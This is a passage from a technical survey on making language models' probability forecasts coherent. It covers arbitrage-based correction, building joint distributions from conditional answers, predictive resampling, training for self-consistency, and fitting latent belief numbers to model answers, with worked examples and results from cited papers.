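1. It generates related questions that must satisfy a known rule together with the original, such as the question's negation.
2. It asks a language model for a probability for each question.
3. It replaces the probabilities with the coherent ones that guarantee the largest profit against the originals under the logarithmic score.
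4. It returns the corrected probability for the original question and discards the rest.

For unconditional questions, the replacement in step 3 is the binary KL correction.

The system isn't automatically consistent even on the rule it uses, because it corrects each question using a different set of related questions. If the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase, the system combines the first two answers into about 0.55 for the original and the last two into about 0.65 for the paraphrase. The researchers reduced this problem by applying the system to its own output several times, but with all ten of their rules, r rounds take 49ʳ model calls per question. With GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, they estimated that one round would cost about $0.02 per question and four rounds about $2,500.

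They therefore tried only a few rules. The table gives results for questions based on news articles, before correction and after four rounds. For total probability, they corrected the forecast four times in a row with new related questions instead of applying the system to its own output. They measured violations as guaranteed profits under the logarithmic score.

| Rule used for correction | Violation of that rule | Average violation, all ten rules | Average squared error |
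|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003, 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Total probability | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Correcting for negation worsened violations of several other rules. The average violation rose from 0.062 to 0.131 for the conditional probability rule and from 0.006 to 0.035 for the rule on the range for "and". Correcting for total probability reduced the average violation of all ten rules, although the share of negation pairs that failed rose from 43% to 53%. Given these mixed results, Paleka and colleagues saw no reliable benefit beyond the chosen rules. They also warn that satisfying a few rules isn't hard, since a forecaster that answers 0.5 to everything satisfies all three rules they used.

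Accuracy probably fell despite the correction's guarantee because the guarantee covers the question and its negation together, while the system keeps only one of the two answers. Suppose the model gives 0.80 to an event that later happens and 0.60 to its opposite. Averaging the log-odds changes these to 0.62 and 0.38. The total logarithmic penalty falls from 1.14 to 0.96, but the penalty for the original question rises from 0.22 to 0.48. Such increases would be common if models handle negated questions worse than plain ones.

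The better results with total probability may not come from coherence either. Each of those corrections adds the model's answers to a new related question, which could improve a forecast even without applying a probability rule. Paleka and colleagues suggest comparing the system with a model that reasons about the same related questions before answering.

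## Building a joint distribution from conditional and partial answers

Correcting answers makes them coherent, but it doesn't supply answers to questions nobody asked. The least-squares correction gave P(L) = 0.575 and P(C) = 0.475 for the two product launches. Given only these two numbers, the range rule for "and" allows the probability that both firms launch to be anywhere from 0.575 + 0.475 − 1 = 0.05 to 0.475.

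### A range, a default or another question

The most cautious option is to report the range of probabilities consistent with the answers. For larger sets of events, a linear program can find this range by minimizing and then maximizing the probability of interest, subject to the answers. The range is all the user needs if the decision would be the same anywhere within it. But ranges are often too wide to be useful. If ten events each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that all ten happen can be anything from 0 to 0.9.

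Someone who needs a single distribution can choose the one with maximum entropy, as the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. Entropy is −Σ p ln p, summed over the atoms, and it is higher when probability is spread more evenly. If we know only the probabilities of single events, the maximum-entropy distribution makes the events independent. The probability that both firms launch is then 0.575 × 0.475 = 0.273, and the probability that all ten events happen is 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35.

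Independence is a strong assumption about two competitors. It means that a launch by the first firm leaves the probability of C at 0.475, although the two answers allow anything from 0.09 to 0.83. The model's corrected answer for both launches was 0.225, which is lower than independence implies.

The result also depends on how finely the user divides the outcomes. If the user splits "both launch" into "both launch, L first" and "both launch, C first", there are now five atoms, and the maximum-entropy probability that both firms launch rises from 0.273 to 0.315, although nobody has learned anything about the firms.

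Abbas covers the case where the single probabilities are known only within bounds, for example because different wordings of a question give different answers. If P(L) is between 0.55 and 0.60 and P(C) is between 0.45 and 0.50, maximizing entropy gives 0.55 and 0.50, the values closest to one half. A user who trusts the middle of each range should fix the probabilities at the midpoints before maximizing entropy.

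The remaining option is to ask another question. For two events, a single answer about "L and C" determines all four atoms. A joint distribution over ten events has 1,023 free numbers, but a user can ask about the ten events and their 45 pairs and let maximum entropy fill in the rest. The resulting pairwise model has one adjustable number for each event and one for each pair, so it can miss patterns that involve three events. If three fair coins always show an even number of heads, every pair looks independent, and the model treats all three as independent even though any two determine the third.

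### Conditionals that contradict each other

People often find it natural to ask how likely one event is if another happens. Suppose a model gives these answers:

| | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of C, depending on L | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Probability of L, depending on C | 0.60 | 0.60 |

According to these answers, C depends on L but L doesn't depend on C. No joint distribution allows this, because each event must shift the other's log-odds by the same amount. In the rain table, the log-odds of a late train are 1.99 higher with rain than without, and the log-odds of rain are 1.99 higher when the train is late than when it is on time. Here a launch by the first firm lowers the log-odds of C by 0.81, but a launch by its competitor leaves the log-odds of L unchanged.

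For two events with no probabilities of 0 or 1, this comparison is a complete test. Arnold, Castillo and Sarabia (2001), in *Conditionally Specified Distributions*, give the general version, a theorem that Arnold and Press published in 1989. Let a(x | y) and b(y | x) be the stated conditionals for two quantities with finitely many values. A joint distribution fits them exactly when they are zero in the same places and, everywhere else,

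a(x | y) / b(y | x) = u(x) × v(y)

for some functions u and v, each of which depends on only one of the quantities.

One can still get a joint distribution from conditionals that fail the test. A dependency network starts from arbitrary values and repeatedly redraws each event from its stated conditional. Heckerman, Chickering and colleagues (2013), in *Dependency Networks for Collaborative Filtering and Data Visualization*, show that this process settles into a single distribution if all the conditionals are positive. When the conditionals are incompatible, however, that distribution depends on the order of the draws:

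| Order of redrawing | Both launch | Only L | Only C | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, then C | 0.240 | 0.360 | 0.240 | 0.160 |
| C, then L | 0.288 | 0.312 | 0.192 | 0.208 |
| Random | 0.264 | 0.336 | 0.216 | 0.184 |

The event drawn last follows its stated conditionals exactly. C therefore depends on L as stated if C is drawn last, but the two events are independent if L is drawn last.

Random order gives a compromise with some assurance of quality. Takabatake and Akaho (2026), in *Reconsidering Dependency Networks from an Information Geometry Perspective*, prove that if some joint distribution has conditionals close to the stated ones, the conditionals of the randomly sampled distribution will be close to those of that joint distribution. Arnold and colleagues instead find a compromise with a linear program. It multiplies each stated conditional by the probability of its condition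 and minimizes the largest gap between this product and the atom's probability. For the launches, the smallest achievable gap is 0.024, and the solution is the same as the random-order row.

These compromises give both directions equal weight, but the answers don't require that. A firm deciding whether to launch its product needs to know how its competitor would respond, so it would prefer the distribution in the first row, which reproduces both conditionals for C. Someone who wants to predict L from C would prefer the second row. The best joint distribution depends on which questions matter and how much.

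### Why conditionals are harder to correct

When P(L), P(C given L) and P(L and C) can all change, a correction has to satisfy

P(L and C) = P(L) × P(C given L).

Because of the product on the right, the coherent answers don't form a convex set. The values 0.2, 0.2 and 0.04 for the three probabilities are coherent, and so are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.64, but their averages, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.34, are incoherent because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. Without convexity, the proof that the nearest coherent point scores better whatever happens no longer applies. There may also be more than one nearest point, and an algorithm can get stuck at a point that is nearer than its immediate neighbors but not the nearest overall.

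If the conditional stays fixed at 0.40, the equation becomes P(L and C) = 0.40 × P(L), which is linear. The linear program of Arnold and colleagues avoids the problem this way. But it measures gaps in the probabilities of atoms, so it gives little weight to conditionals on unlikely events. If P(L) is 0.01, changing P(C given L) from 0.60 to 0.30 changes the probability of both launches by only 0.003. That penalty may be too small for a firm that wants to know what would happen if it did launch.

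Asking about "L and C" instead of "C given L" is often simpler, because every answer is then unconditional and the ordinary correction works. This is less helpful when L is rare. If P(L) is 0.01, answers of 0.004 and 0.006 for "L and C" look almost the same, but they imply conditional probabilities of 40% and 60%.

### Hidden words and missing columns

Researchers have tried these methods on systems trained to fill in gaps. BERT, a language model from 2018, predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides. If two words are hidden, its predictions for each word given the other may not fit any single joint distribution. *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (Torroba Hennigen and Kim, 2023) compared four ways of constructing a joint distribution. The table gives the perplexity per word (lower is better) for the smaller of two BERT models on SNLI, a collection of sentences.

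| Construction | Random pairs of words | Adjacent words |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the two words as independent | 19.0 | 74.7 |
| Multiply the conditionals, then normalize | 21.7 | 126.1 |
| Use a formula that is exact for compatible conditionals | 22.6 | 589.0 |
| Find the joint distribution with the nearest conditionals | 12.7 | 21.6 |

The formula that is exact for compatible conditionals did worse than assuming independence, so it is risky to use without testing compatibility first. Finding the nearest coherent conditionals worked best. On SNLI, these even predicted single words better than BERT's original conditionals, though on a second collection, XSUM, they did slightly worse. The method took more than 28,000 runs of the model per example, for only two words.

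Tabular foundation models do something similar for data tables, using example rows to predict a missing column from the others. Klötergens, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?*, used six of them to build joint distributions for pairs of columns, predicting one column first and then the other. All six models gave different joint distributions for the two orders on every dataset. The researchers measured the difference by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For TabFM, the most consistent of the six at predicting categories, the average distance ranged from 0.004 to 0.059 across datasets, but it reached 0.76 for one row.

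More accurate models were not reliably more consistent. TabDPT was among the less consistent models when the order changed, even though it had learned to predict each column from the others, which might be expected to align the two directions. But a large disagreement guarantees some error. Klötergens and colleagues prove that the squared distance between the two joint distributions can't exceed the sum of their KL divergences from the truth. The L-then-C and C-then-L distributions above are 0.096 apart, so their divergences must add up to at least 0.0092.

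### Three sources of error

A joint distribution can fail to match a model's answers for different reasons, which call for different remedies. In *Finite-Query Coherent Projection of Black-Box Conditional Predictions*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) weight every possible question and define a joint distribution's error as the weighted average KL divergence from the model's conditionals to the distribution's own. They split this error into three parts: disagreement that no joint distribution can remove, error from restricting the search to one family of distributions, and error from asking too few questions.

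Suppose all four conditional questions about the launches have equal weight. To save effort, a user assumes that the events are independent and asks only for P(C given L) and P(L given C). The answers are 0.40 and 0.60, so the user takes these as P(C) and P(L). The total error is 0.0203:

| Source of error | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions in the answers | Error of the best joint distribution of any kind | 0.0050 |
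| The assumption of independence | Extra error of the best independent distribution, which has P(C) = 0.50 and P(L) = 0.60 | 0.0051 |
| Too few questions | Extra error from using 0.40 for C instead of 0.50 | 0.0102 |

Asking the other two questions would remove only the 0.0102. Dropping the assumption of independence as well would remove another 0.0051. The last 0.0050 would stay unless asking differently made the answers less contradictory.

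### How many questions are enough

Wu and colleagues also worked out how quickly the error from asking too few questions can shrink. They consider d yes-or-no events, and each question asks for the probability of one event given the outcomes of all the others. The answers can be arbitrary and contradictory, but each one is exact and never changes. The user draws B questions at random, counting repeats, and fits a pairwise model whose parameters have a limited overall size R (the square root of the sum of their squares). For the best possible method facing the hardest set of answers, the expected extra error is proportional to

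the smaller of R√(d / B) and d² / B.

Up to about d³/R² questions, halving the error takes four times as many questions. Beyond that, it takes twice as many.

The theorem requires d to be large and R√d to stay below a fixed constant M. B must be at least C × d³, where C is another constant, and at most the cube root of d × 2ᵈ⁻¹, the number of possible questions. These conditions exclude most practical forecasting problems. If C were 1, they would require at least 45 events and about 91,000 questions. With M = 1 and 45 events, the typical conditional probability in the fitted model would be within one percentage point of 50%. The upper limit on the error also holds for smaller sets, but the proof that no method can do better doesn't cover them.

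Two simpler results in the same paper are more useful for planning. If a model's answers are exact and come from a pairwise distribution over d events, d(d + 1)/2 well-chosen questions are enough to recover the distribution, which is 210 questions for 20 events. But if one event can depend on the other 19 in any way, no method can guarantee a small error with fewer than 2¹⁸ = 262,144 questions, even if the answers are perfectly coherent. Coherence does little to reduce the number of questions unless the user can also assume a simple structure.

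### Fitting one direction can harm the other

Wu and colleagues tested the choice of weights on TabPFN, a tabular foundation model. For each row of a table, they collected its predictions for column A alone, column B alone, A given B, and B given A. On a dataset of cars, they first fitted the joint distribution to the conditionals alone. The resulting single-column distributions differed from TabPFN's direct predictions by an average total variation distance of 0.207. They then required the joint distribution to keep the single-column predictions and adjusted only how the columns depend on each other.

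With equal weight on both directions, the average error on 64 new rows of the car data was 0.040, compared with 0.504 when the columns were treated as independent. In tests on two other datasets, each split in three ways, the error fell by about 98% for mushrooms and by 50% to 67% for a bank's marketing records, where it was small to begin with.

Fitting only one conditional had mixed effects on the other. In the mushroom data, A was whether a mushroom is edible and B was the color of its cap. Fitting edibility given color also improved color given edibility, compared with treating the two as independent. But fitting color given edibility made edibility given color worse. In the bank data, fitting B given A again made A given B worse, while the effect of fitting A given B on B given A was unclear.

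In the launch example, for instance, the independent distribution matches the stated 0.60 for L whether or not C happens, but fitting the conditionals for C exactly changes P(L given C) to 0.50 and P(L given not C) to 0.69. Wu and colleagues compared every joint distribution with TabPFN's own predictions, not with real outcomes, so it is still unknown whether the fitted distributions were more accurate.

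### Choosing a structure, a budget and held-out questions

1. List the questions that matter for the decision and give each a weight before looking at any answers. If both directions of a conditional matter, include both.
2. Set aside about a fifth of the questions for testing. Include some conditionals in the opposite direction from those used for fitting, and some questions about three events at once.
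3. Start with a pairwise model. Up to about 20 events, a computer can still list all the atoms. Add a term for three events only if there is a specific reason to expect one, such as a third firm that will launch only if exactly one of the others does.
4. Base the budget on the number of free parameters. A pairwise model of ten events has 55, so asking about every event and every pair in three wordings takes 165 calls, plus the test questions.
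5. Ask for "and" events instead of conditionals where possible, and correct the answers before fitting. For rare conditions, ask for the conditional directly and treat the probability of the condition as fixed.
6. Fit the model to half of the answers and then to all of them. If the error on the test questions is still falling, ask more questions. If it has leveled off, try a richer structure. If that doesn't help either, the rest is probably contradiction or noise in the answers, and the variation between wordings gives an idea of how much is noise.
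7. Compare the result with a model that treats all the events as independent. If it does no better on the test questions, there is no evidence that the fitted dependencies are real.
8. Before relying on any probability that nobody asked for, compute the range that the corrected answers allow. If the decision would change within that range, ask the question directly.

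## Stabilizing answers by resampling and by training

Correcting a model's answers doesn't change the model, so its answers to each new set of questions must be corrected too. The alternative is to change how the model produces its answers. Researchers have tried both asking a model the same question repeatedly until its probabilities stabilize and training models to be more consistent.

### What a forecaster's future predictions imply

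Resampling relies on the martingale property, the condition that a forecaster's expected future prediction equals its current one. Suppose a new drug has cured two of three patients, and two forecasters each give the next patient a 0.60 chance of recovery.

| Forecaster | Now | If the next patient recovers | If not | Expected next prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.60 |
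| Drifting | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.70 |

Both forecasters will change their prediction after seeing the next patient. But the drifting one can already expect its next prediction to be more optimistic, which contradicts its current prediction of 0.60.

A forecaster with the martingale property has more than a single number for the next patient. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, describe how to extract the rest by a procedure they call predictive resampling:

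1. Draw an outcome for the next patient from the forecaster's prediction.
2. Add it to the data as if it were real, and get a new prediction.
3. Continue until the prediction barely changes.
4. Start again from the original data, many times.

A theorem by Joseph Doob guarantees that the predictions settle in each run, though usually at a different value each time. The distribution of these values is the martingale posterior. The steady forecaster's predictions follow the rule (recoveries + 1) / (patients + 2), and its runs settle at values that average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.20. A forecaster who is certain that the drug cures exactly 60% of patients also predicts 0.60 for the next patient, but all its runs stay at that value. The spread of the runs shows that the steady forecaster is much less sure of the recovery rate.

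In this sense, predictions alone are enough to recover a belief state. Fong and colleagues showed this with ten measurements for which they could calculate the exact Bayesian answer. They simulated a thousand further measurements per run, and the distribution of the final values matched that answer almost exactly. According to *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025), the martingale posterior matches the ordinary Bayesian posterior when the order of the observations doesn't affect their joint probability.

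Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether language models have the property. They gave models such as Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a series of random observations and had them continue it. When the data were 50 zeros and ones, most models passed the test over the next 25 values, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Violations were more frequent over the next 100 values. With normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. Both GPT models tested on invented patient records also failed.

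Falck and colleagues call this "introspective hallucination", because a model's predictions shift on average when its only new data are values it made up. They also explain that long runs are a harsh test, because a model that departs from correct updating with probability 0.01 at each step would have a 22% chance of at least one departure over 25 steps and a 63% chance over 100. The models were general-purpose ones from 2024 or earlier, and people don't normally use them to continue lists of random numbers.

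### Answering one question a hundred times

In *From Drift to Coherence*, SongEun Kim and four colleagues, including Fong, moved the test to multiple-choice questions on common sense (CommonsenseQA), school science (AI2-ARC) and general knowledge (TinyMMLU). They used small open models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. In their method, prompted predictive resampling, they prompt the model to write a long list of answers to one question, with one letter per line (100 lines for Llama). The model is instructed to decide how probable each option is and then to draw every letter independently from those probabilities. The researchers could read the model's prediction for each line from the token probabilities, so they didn't have to estimate it from samples.

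Averaged over many runs, Llama's probabilities drifted for roughly the first five answers and then leveled off. The researchers compare this drift to the "burn-in" of a simulation, the early part that statisticians discard. To shorten it, they asked the question separately in the ordinary way, up to five times, and put the resulting letters at the start of the list. These seed answers greatly reduced the drift.

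They also fine-tuned the models to remove the drift altogether. Let p₁ be the average prediction for an early answer and p₂ the average prediction for a later one, both within the next six answers. The self-consistency loss is

loss = −Σ p₂(a) ln p₁(a), summed over the options a.

Training treats p₂ as fixed and adjusts the model to move p₁ towards it. If p₂ gives two options 0.70 and 0.30 while p₁ gives them 0.60 and 0.40, the loss is 0.632. It falls to its minimum of 0.611 when p₁ matches p₂. The loss doesn't depend on the correct answer to the question. The researchers prove that if the KL divergence between the predictions in every such pair is at most ε, after any history, the violation of the martingale property is at most proportional to √ε. Fine-tuning reduced drift on all three sets of questions tested, although the training questions came only from CommonsenseQA.

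The table gives the results for Llama. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy: general knowledge | Science | Common sense | Calibration error: general knowledge | Science | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 61.2% | 80.5% | 78.0% | 0.246 | 0.125 | 0.107 |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 46.0% | 62.6% | 50.0% | 0.176 | 0.162 | 0.127 |
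| Repeated answers, five seeds | 61.2% | 80.7% | 78.0% | 0.128 | 0.126 | 0.197 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 62.2% | 80.5% | 77.0% | 0.157 | 0.085 | 0.067 |

Fine-tuning with five seeds improved Llama's calibration on every set with almost no loss of accuracy. OLMo's calibration improved less, and its squared error rose slightly on two of the three sets. Using the seeds without fine-tuning nearly doubled Llama's calibration error on common sense. The researchers acknowledge that less drift doesn't reliably mean better calibration.

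### What the answers settle on

The paper describes the settled probabilities as the model's "true" belief, which the model initially fails to reach. But without seeds, the settled answers were 15 to 28 percentage points less accurate than Llama's ordinary answers, which is evidence against that description.

The seeds restore the accuracy, but they are ordinary answers, so the model may just be continuing a list that already contains them. The researchers argue that seeding leaves the average long-run prediction unchanged. That can't be right for these data, because the researchers take the model's final answer from that average, and seeding raised the share of correct answers on common-sense questions from 50% to 78%. Their argument requires the seeds to have the same distribution as the answers in the list, but the seeds come from a different prompt.

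Steady averages also don't establish the martingale property, as the researchers note. A model could pick A or B at random for the first line and then strictly alternate. Across runs, its average probability of A would be 0.50 on every line. But after an A, its probability of A would be 0 on the next line and 1 on the line after that. The prompt for OLMo forbids such patterns. The paper's main measure of drift is stricter than an average. For likely histories of up to eight answers, it compares the prediction for the next answer with the predictions for later ones. Seeds and fine-tuning reduced this measure too.

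Even a perfect martingale wouldn't show that the final value existed beforehand. The steady forecaster's predictions are the same as for an urn with three red balls and two blue ones, where each ball drawn goes back in with another of the same color. The share of red settles in every run, but its final value depends mostly on the early draws. This makes sense for the drug, because each final value stands for a possible recovery rate. A multiple-choice question has one right answer and no such rate, and the model's own letters add no information about which answer is right.

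The prompt says not to take earlier lines into account, so a model that followed it would give the same probabilities on every line. Llama's probabilities drifted, which shows that it didn't follow the prompt. The researchers tentatively suggest a feedback loop, in which the earlier letters become context that steadies the later ones. If so, the stability comes at least partly from the list.

If Llama ordinarily answers B, a tester could check this by starting the list with five Cs and seeing where the probabilities settle. They should return to B if the model held that belief before the list, but will stay near C if it is copying its context.

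### Training towards a single posterior

The martingale property concerns how the probability for a single question changes over time. A model could satisfy it for "Will the first firm launch?" and for "Will the first firm not launch?" and still give both a probability of 0.60. Training for coherence across questions needs an objective that links them.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out such an objective for Scientist AI, a design from the research organization LawZero. Its Predictor gives a probability Q(y | x) to any statement y in a context x. Training minimizes a quantity J that is never negative and is zero only if

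Q(y | x) = P(y | x, data) for every possible question,

where P is the Bayesian posterior, the result of updating a fixed prior on a fixed set of data. Since P is a single distribution, a Predictor that reached J = 0 would be coherent across all questions.

The data distinguish facts from claims. A newspaper's report that a firm is ready to launch is recorded as "the newspaper reported that the firm is ready". Whether the firm is ready becomes a latent variable, which the Predictor must estimate from everything the firm's readiness would explain. A second component, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that bear on a question. The Predictor can answer the question directly or average over these explanations.

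Suppose the Explainer proposes "the product has passed its final tests". The Predictor gives this a probability of 0.70, and puts the chance of a launch at 0.75 if it is true and 0.25 if it is false. The weighted average is 0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.60. If the Predictor answers 0.50 when asked directly about the launch, at least one of these four probabilities must differ from the posterior, so J is above zero and training has an error to correct. Potash points out that agreement between the direct answer and the weighted average is the law of total probability, which the best current models already come close to satisfying on Potash's test items.

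Matching the posterior is a stronger requirement than coherence, because many distributions are coherent but only one is the posterior. The data should therefore rule out a Predictor that is consistently wrong about the data. Bengio and colleagues also define a failure of caution, in which the Predictor is confident and the posterior isn't. At a tolerance of 0.1, this means the Predictor gives a statement a probability above 0.95 when the posterior gives it less than 0.90, or the equivalent near zero. They argue that such failures become vanishingly rare with enough computation, assuming that training converges to the posterior.

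The posterior can still be wrong if the prior is bad or there is too little data. It is usually impossible to compute exactly, so nobody could directly check how closely a Predictor approximates it. The penalty for inconsistent explanations applies only to what the Explainer can put into words, and Bengio and colleagues concede that a network might encode beliefs that the Explainer never states. The paper sets requirements for J but gives no formula, and it reports no trained system.

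### Training models to act on their own probabilities

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, trained models with the narrower aim of keeping a model's probability the same when the stakes change and making its decision follow from that probability. They tested six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families on 200 cases drawn from 20 public datasets.

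One case describes a 27-year-old student who has failed every course so far. The researchers first asked for the probability that the student would drop out, five times, and averaged the answers. In a new conversation they added costs and asked for both a probability and a decision. If unnecessary support costs 100 and missing a dropout costs 1,000, offering support is the better choice whenever the probability of dropping out is at least

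100 / (100 + 1,000) = 0.091.

The prompts used five pairs of costs and eight ways of framing the choice, such as insurance, a bet or a trade. Asking every combination twice made 16,000 prompts.

When the untrained models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Mentioning the costs also moved their probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24, not counting random variation. The researchers removed random variation by subtracting its square from the square of the average shift, so an average shift of 0.20 with random variation of 0.12 leaves √(0.20² − 0.12²) = 0.16.

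The training targets were each model's own average probability from before the costs appeared and the decision it implied, not the real outcomes. Training on short answers cut the excess shift to between 0.02 and 0.12 and reduced wrong decisions in every model. When the training examples included worked reasoning, three of the six models made the wrong decision in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar framings.

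Decisions held up well on new subjects but not on new kinds of framing, where the models trained on short answers still got 16% to 43% wrong. How much the probabilities shifted barely depended on the framing, but they shifted two to three times as much on new subjects.

Yamin and colleagues also replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence in half of the cases. When answering directly, untrained models correctly identified what information was missing, if any, only 11% to 43% of the time. Training on short answers raised this to between 85% and 99.7%.

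Because the targets are the model's own answers, this method preserves the model's existing estimates, including the wrong ones. It also wouldn't remove contradictions between the probabilities of different events. A model that assigns 0.60 to both a launch and no launch would learn to repeat both numbers reliably and to act on each of them.

### Arbitrage profit as a reward

The arbitrage profit does link separate events, and Andrews proposes using it as a training penalty. A program would generate events with known logical relations, query the model about each one, and penalize it by the profit its answers allow. Andrews recommends giving the model one fixed role within each batch, such as a weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

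The bets that earn the profit also show how to reduce it. The best bet against the four answers about the product launches includes selling a quarter of a ticket on L, so lowering P(L) by 0.01 reduces the profit by a quarter of that, from 0.025 to 0.0225. Answers outside the best bet get no correction until the larger contradiction is gone.

This doesn't require knowing outcomes, so it works for events that are years away. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about a stock's return on a single day two, five and ten years ahead. The average profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, over three times the figure for the next day. They suggest using the profit as a training reward for whole sets of answers, since it is exact and might be less noisy than a reward estimated by another model. The questions should go into separate conversations during training, or the model may learn to make answers agree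 only when it can see them together.

Neither paper trained a model this way, but Andrews cites some encouraging related results. Betz and Richardson made language models trained on synthetic data more coherent through self-training. Chandak and colleagues rewarded a model for accurate forecasts and found that its arbitrage violations also fell, although the reward did not include consistency. This makes sense because, by the theorem on proper scoring rules, any incoherent set of answers scores worse than some coherent set.

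### Coherent but useless

A model can earn a perfect coherence reward without knowing anything. It could be dogmatic and treat one outcome as certain, or it could be uninformative and give every event the same probability as its opposite. Suppose half of a large set of events each have an 80% chance of happening and the other half a 20% chance. Four forecasters give probabilities for these events and for their opposites:

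| Forecaster | Probabilities for the two halves | Arbitrage profit | Average squared error | Average logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| Informed but slightly incoherent | 0.82 and 0.22 (opposites 0.20 and 0.80) | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| Uninformative | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.69 |
| Dogmatic | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.200 | Infinite |

The slightly incoherent forecaster is the worst of the four when judged by profit alone, though its forecasts are almost as good as the best. Adding the profit to an accuracy score helps only if the profit is weighted sensibly. If the total penalty is the squared error plus four times the profit, the dogmatic forecaster already does better than the slightly incoherent one, with a penalty of 0.2000 compared with 0.2004.

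The self-consistency loss has the same weakness, because a model that gave every option the same probability on every line would have no drift.

A calibration check detects the dogmatic forecaster, because the events it calls certain happen only 80% of the time. The uninformative forecaster passes that check because half of all the events happen. Two other measures reveal the problem: its squared error, and the equal average probabilities it gives to events that happened and events that didn't. A trainer should therefore track a proper score alongside calibration, and compare the model with both its earlier version and a forecaster that always gives the overall frequency.

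These checks require events with known outcomes that the model can't have memorized. A model that had memorized every outcome would have perfect accuracy and an arbitrage profit of zero, even if it couldn't forecast anything. To limit this problem, Andrews and Sarkar chose trading days after the release of GPT-OSS-120B. Questions with calculable probabilities, like Potash's, can be used without waiting for outcomes. Some test questions should also cover subjects outside the training, since the probabilities from Yamin and colleagues' trained models were much less steady on those subjects.

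## Checking the distribution against other answers and choices

The method used to correct or fit a distribution makes it coherent, so its coherence is not evidence that it describes the model. Better evidence comes from testing whether the distribution predicts answers or choices that were not used to build it.

The least-squares correction for the product launches put the probability that both firms launch at 0.225, only the first at 0.35, only its competitor at 0.25, and neither at 0.175. Suppose a supplier makes a part that will sell only if exactly one firm launches. The distribution gives this a probability of 0.60, although nobody has asked the model about it. A tester can check that figure in three ways:

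| Check | What the tester does | What would fit the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out probability | Asks how likely it is that exactly one firm launches | An answer near 0.60 |
| Held-out decision | Asks whether to spend 55 on parts that will sell for 100 if exactly one firm launches, and for nothing otherwise | "Yes", because 0.60 × 100 is more than 55 |
| Outcome | Waits to see what happens, for this event and many others | Events with a probability of 0.60 happen about 60% of the time |

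Held-out answers and decisions test whether the distribution describes the model, while outcomes test whether anyone should rely on it. If the model is badly informed, a distribution that describes it accurately will predict its answers and decisions but not the outcomes. Replacing the model's probabilities with historical frequencies might improve the forecasts but make them a worse guide to the model's later answers.

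### One latent number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single number per case can predict a model's answers to many different prompts. They call this number z and interpret it as the model's degree of belief in an event. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- *Kidney disease.* The model reads a patient's profile from a US health survey. The event is that the patient has chronic kidney disease.
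- *Werewolf.* The model reads the transcript of a game in which hidden "werewolves" try to eliminate the other players. The event is that a particular player is a werewolf.
- *Social science.* The model reads the materials of a survey experiment. The event is that the average response is higher in condition A than in condition B.

Each of nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, answered 16 prompts per case. Three prompts asked how likely the event was: as a number, on a five-point scale, and as a choice between five ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision. One of these gave no stakes and simply asked, for example, whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 used three framings at four levels each. At one of those levels, the framings for kidney disease were:

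- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- Missing a case costs four times as much as screening a healthy patient.
- A bet gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

Someone who cares only about the average result should say yes to all three or to none, because at a ratio of r to 1, saying yes is worthwhile when the probability is at least 1 / (r + 1).

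The statistical model treats each answer as a noisy signal of z. A written probability follows a Beta distribution, which covers the numbers from 0 to 1:

written probability ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ).

Its average is z, and a larger φ means less scatter. For decision j, the equation is

log-odds of "yes" = αⱼ + βⱼ × (log-odds of z), with βⱼ > 0.

The two questions with five options use a similar equation. Given z, the model treats all 16 answers as independent, so z has to account for any correlation among them. If α is 2.2 and β is 2, the probability of "yes" is 0.10 when z is 0.10, 0.50 when z is 0.25, and 0.80 when z is 0.40. The fitted decision threshold is then 0.25, where both answers are equally likely. A larger β makes the switch from "no" to "yes" sharper.

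The equations need such a restricted form because an unrestricted one could fit any set of answers. Sixteen yes-or-no answers can be written as the first 16 binary digits of z. A function that returned the jth digit would then reproduce answer j, even if the answers contradicted each other. Requiring β to be positive rules this out, because a higher z can only make "yes" more likely. Wilder's blog post *do llms have beliefs* argues more generally that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs, and that any behavior makes sense if we attribute strange enough beliefs and preferences to it. Calling z a belief therefore requires some standard for how beliefs should affect choices.

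Smolin and Wilder also tried two looser versions, one with more flexible rising curves and one with two latent numbers per case. Neither predicted the answers noticeably better.

### How well the number predicts

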